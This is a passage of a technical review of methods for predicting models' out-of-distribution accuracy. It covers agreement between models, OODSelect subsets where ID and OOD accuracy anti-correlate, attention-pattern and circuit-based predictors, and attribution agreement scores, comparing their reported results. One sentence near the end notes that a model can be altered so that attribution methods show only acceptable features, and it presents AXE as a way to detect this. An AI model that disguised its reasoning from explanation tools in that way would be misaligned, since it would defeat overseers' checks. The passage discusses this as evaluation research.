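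1. Run several models on ID data and on unlabelled data from the new site.
2. For each pair of models, measure how often they agree on each dataset, and apply the probit transformation.
3. Fit a line through the pairs.
4. Insert a model's ID accuracy into the equation of the line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the ID data and 70% of the new data, and another pair agrees on 95% and 79%. These pairs give the line in the earlier example, so a model with 92% ID accuracy should get about 73% of the new data right. An agreement score based on masks does not estimate accuracy on the new data.

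The method fails if the models' errors are too similar. If every model relies on the background and the usual backgrounds are reversed at the new site, the models can still agree while most of their answers are wrong. A measure of whether they rely on the bird could help in this case.

### Subsets where the line reverses

ID and OOD accuracy can be strongly correlated overall even when better ID accuracy goes with *worse* OOD accuracy on a large group of examples. In an invented example, three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. The OOD data are 60% daylight photographs, on which the models score 50%, 70% and 90%, and 40% infrared photographs, on which they score 50%, 45% and 40%. Their overall OOD accuracies are 50%, 60% and 70%, as accuracy on the line predicts, but the model with the highest ID accuracy is the worst on infrared photographs.

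Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches for such groups. It starts from a table of which models classify which OOD examples correctly, then looks for a subset of S examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. There are far too many subsets to check one by one, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

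corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. A search for negative correlations could easily find one that holds only for the models used in the search. The researchers therefore used 60% of the models to select the examples, another 20% to tune the method and the rest to measure the correlations.

For each setting, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' ranks, which makes it less sensitive to a few unusual models.

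| Setting | Correlation, all OOD data | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments, other groups mentioned | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, new photograph collection | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
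| Terra Incognita, new camera location | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset covers more than half of the OOD data. For hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably cause the negative correlation at those subset sizes. The reversal looks much more reliable for the toxic comments and Terra Incognita.

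Random subsets of a similar size mostly kept the positive correlation. Small subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. On chest X-rays, the reversal still appeared when the researchers selected examples using one family of architectures and tested another family on them.

Some evidence suggests that the selected examples have features in common. In Terra Incognita, they include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures look more like the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight. In the chest X-ray subset, a category of pleural conditions was more common than in the full set (68% against 61%), while the share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same (39% against 38%). Language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions of the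 photograph subsets.

The line could also reverse even if the models use no shortcut, because the new hospital may label some conditions differently. A model that has learned the original hospital's labels more accurately would then get more of those cases "wrong". The comparison with the most misclassified examples does not rule this out, because nearly every model fails on those, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Vision-language models not trained on these tasks showed no reversal. Their accuracies on the ID data and the selected examples had correlations of at least 0.62. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets may be new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

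If shortcuts cause the reversal, a score based on the features a model relies on would be most valuable on these subsets. The model with the highest ID accuracy would be among the worst on these examples. Reversing the sign of ID accuracy would predict performance on them well, but a developer usually doesn't know before release which kind of example will be common at the new site. A good measure of reliance on the relevant features would not need its sign changed for either kind.

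Salaudeen and colleagues did not test an attribution or agreement score on the subsets, so their study doesn't show whether one would work there. They have released the subsets, so this can be tested. The ALIGN experiments also used VLCS and Terra Incognita, but the reported gains are for whole test sets and could hide losses on examples like these.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should predict its failures before they happen. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann et al., 2025) tested such predictions on hundreds of small transformers. The models' in-distribution accuracy was almost perfect, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

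The first task was to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". The counting rule accepts the OOD strings, such as "())(", but the nesting rule rejects them. Li and colleagues counted rejection as correct.

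They trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads (units that each compute one set of attention weights), the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the random seed. For each head, they checked whether its attention separated the positions that break the nesting rule from the other positions. In "())(", only the third position breaks the rule. If a head did this on at least 80% of the relevant ID strings, they predicted that its model would use the nesting rule on OOD strings.

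The test is close to an agreement score, except that a formula, not a person, supplies the mask. It compares attention with the positions that matter under the correct rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that passed the test had OOD accuracy above 50%. The test identified 68% of the models above that threshold.

The second task was to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Both rules gave the same answers in training. The 79 models had about 19 million parameters each and differed in almost nothing but their random seeds. The test was whether an early head put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at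 least 80% of ID sentences.

The table gives AUROC for predicting which rule a model would use. "Unseen settings" means the predictor was tested on models with a combination of depth and weight decay that was not in the data used to fit it.

| Predictor | Brackets, random split | Brackets, unseen settings | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks the correct rule | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
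| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 | – |

Training settings alone were the best predictor of failure when similar models were available for comparison. Without such models, they were little better than chance, but attention patterns kept some of their predictive value. This is good evidence that a model's internals can add to what its developer already knows, even when in-distribution accuracy doesn't help predict failure.

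The study is weaker evidence for comparing the models' internals with a correct answer. General attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position, did about as well as the head test, even though they use no knowledge of either rule. In question formation, 76% of the models that passed the head test used the main-clause rule, compared with about 67% of all the models, as inferred from the reported figures.

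Li and colleagues then tested whether the patterns caused the behaviour by making every head spread its attention evenly. This lowered OOD accuracy in bracket models with heads that attended to rule-breaking positions in OOD strings, but raised it in models with heads that attended to the other positions. The second pattern therefore worked against the nesting rule, even though models that had it were more likely to follow the rule. In question formation, flattening the attention of the selected heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

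For the bracket result, the researchers sorted those heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, which a developer would not have. When they sorted heads by behaviour on ID strings, as the prediction test does, flattening attention tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The question-formation result is therefore the clearer example of a predictor that is useful but has no demonstrated causal role.

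These experiments also show a limit of faithfulness tests on ID data. Flattening attention in the bracket models reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, but its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.24, so a component that seems unimportant on ID inputs can still matter on OOD ones. Eighteen one-layer models classified OOD strings by checking only the first bracket. They could not have been using this rule on ID strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. An agreement score computed on ID data could easily miss such a shortcut.

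### Dependencies inside vision transformers

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, studied larger models and ordinary image datasets. They estimated how much a vision transformer's output depends on each connection between its components by approximating how the output would change if an average value replaced that connection's signal. They called the resulting weighted network a circuit. This is a form of attribution, but it scores parts of the model instead of parts of the image, so there is no human mask to compare it with.

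Peng and colleagues derive two measures from the circuit. *Dependency depth bias*, used to choose between models before release, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a model's dependence on deep layers and its dependence on shallow ones. Deep layers tend to represent more abstract features, which should be less sensitive to changes in style or equipment. The *circuit shift score*, used to monitor a model after release, measures how much its circuit changes between in-distribution data and new data. They report that the two measures improve on existing label-free predictors by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%, respectively.

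The gain looks smaller when choosing between models. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Training on one style and testing on another gives 12 possible transfers, and the training settings allow up to 144 models per style. The table averages the results that *Inside-Out* lists for each transfer.

| Predictor | Average R² | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.77 | 0.88 |
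| Average confidence | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Depth bias, all connections | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Depth bias, connections between deep layers | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Depth bias, connections to the output | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The best version of depth bias explains clearly more of the variation than ID accuracy does, but it is only slightly better at ranking the models, which is what matters when choosing one. The result also depends on which connections the measure includes.

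The models varied widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to achieve. Those trained from random weights averaged 20% OOD accuracy on PACS, where guessing among the seven classes would give 14%. Four groups that started from well-trained models averaged between 66% and 70%. A developer would be choosing among those four, and ID accuracy was a poor predictor of OOD accuracy there. The group with the highest average ID accuracy, 96.6%, had an OOD accuracy of 67.7%. Two groups based on CLIP had lower ID accuracies, about 92%, but higher OOD accuracies, about 69%. The correlations for the whole population do not show whether depth bias is a better predictor in this harder comparison.

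The circuit shift score compares datasets for one model rather than comparing models with one another. The evidence for it on PACS is also limited, because the nine test sets are three styles, each split at random into three parts, and so provide only about three independent comparisons.

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract a separate circuit for each class in each domain. Their score is the average similarity between circuits of the same class minus the average similarity between circuits of different classes. If these averages are 0.85 and 0.25, the score is 0.60. A high score means that the model computes each class in much the same way in both domains and keeps the classes distinct.

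Across 48 models on PACS, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a popular measure of similarity between sets of internal activations. Banerjee and colleagues say it also beat methods that use data from the target domain. But in Peng and colleagues' tests on PACS, ID accuracy alone had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy. The two studies used different models, so their results are not directly comparable, but Peng and colleagues' result shows that a simple baseline can score this high on PACS.

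Banerjee and colleagues describe their score as needing no target data, but the formula compares the training domain with other domains, so a developer still needs images from outside the training domain. They also prove that the score recovers the true ranking of models as the number of sampled domains grows. The proof assumes that models with higher OOD accuracy always have a higher true score, which is the main claim that needs support. PACS has only four domains, so a guarantee for large numbers of domains is of little use there.

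An older measure, from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, has a more direct link to shortcuts. It is the average distance between a model's internal representations of two groups with the same class but different spurious features, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell as this distance grew. Zhang and colleagues proved that, apart from a term for sampling error,

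worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B × C × distance

where B limits the size of the last layer's weights and C limits how fast the loss can change. The bound concerns groups that already occur in the training data, and calculating the distance requires group labels, which already let a developer measure worst-group accuracy directly.

### What a single agreement score can hide

Comparing models with an ideal explanation can also hide differences in how they perform under shift. Suppose an object feature x, a background feature b and a camera mark c all equal the label y in training, where y is −1 or 1. One model outputs x + 2b and another outputs x + 2c. Both are always right on ID data, and if the mask contains only x, both have a third of their gradient inside it. At a new site where b becomes −y but x and c still equal y, the first model is always wrong and the second is always right.

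The full attributions distinguish the two models, since one highlights the background and the other highlights the camera mark. The agreement score loses this difference because it measures only how much attribution falls outside the mask. Developers with several equally accurate models would learn more by comparing the models' attributions and then testing the features on which they differ.

This is also the argument behind AXE, a 2025 method for evaluating explanations without an ideal one. Someone can also alter a model so that its predictions stay the same while an attribution method highlights only acceptable features. Comparison with an ideal explanation would give the misleading explanation a good score. AXE is meant to detect the deception by judging whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour. It does not predict OOD accuracy, so it can serve as a check before using attribution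 but cannot replace the predictors below.

### The predictors compared

These results come from different tasks and collections of models, so the numbers in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Predictor | What it needs | Best reported result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | Labelled ID test data | Correlation of 0.99 on tissue slides (Salaudeen and colleagues) | Correlation of −0.96 on 47% of the toxic-comment data |
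| Agreement between models | Several models, labelled ID data and unlabelled new data | Estimates OOD accuracy without new labels (Baek and colleagues) | Models that share a shortcut can agree on wrong answers |
| Average confidence | Unlabelled new data | Rank correlation of 0.91 from cartoons to sketches (*Inside-Out*) | 0.53 from photographs to sketches |
| Accuracy on ten new examples | Ten labels from the new site | 94.5% of model pairs ranked correctly (Singhal and colleagues) | About 55% for some pairs with different architectures |
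| Attention patterns | Access to internals, and similar models with known OOD behaviour to fit the statistics | AUROC of 0.88 on brackets (Li and colleagues) | 0.75 for unseen training settings |
| Dependency depth bias | Access to internals and unlabelled data | Average rank correlation of 0.90 on PACS (*Inside-Out*) | ID accuracy reached 0.88 on the same models |
| Circuit alignment | Access to internals and images from several domains | Rank correlation of 0.88 on PACS (Banerjee and colleagues) | The ranking guarantee assumes the link it is meant to support |
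| Distance between groups | Group labels | Follows worst-group accuracy on coloured digits (Zhang and colleagues) | Cannot cover groups that nobody has labelled |
| Agreement with human masks | Masks and a faithful attribution method | Rank correlation of 0.81 across six Waterbirds models (Yang and colleagues) | About zero in visual question answering once ID accuracy is known (Ying and colleagues) |
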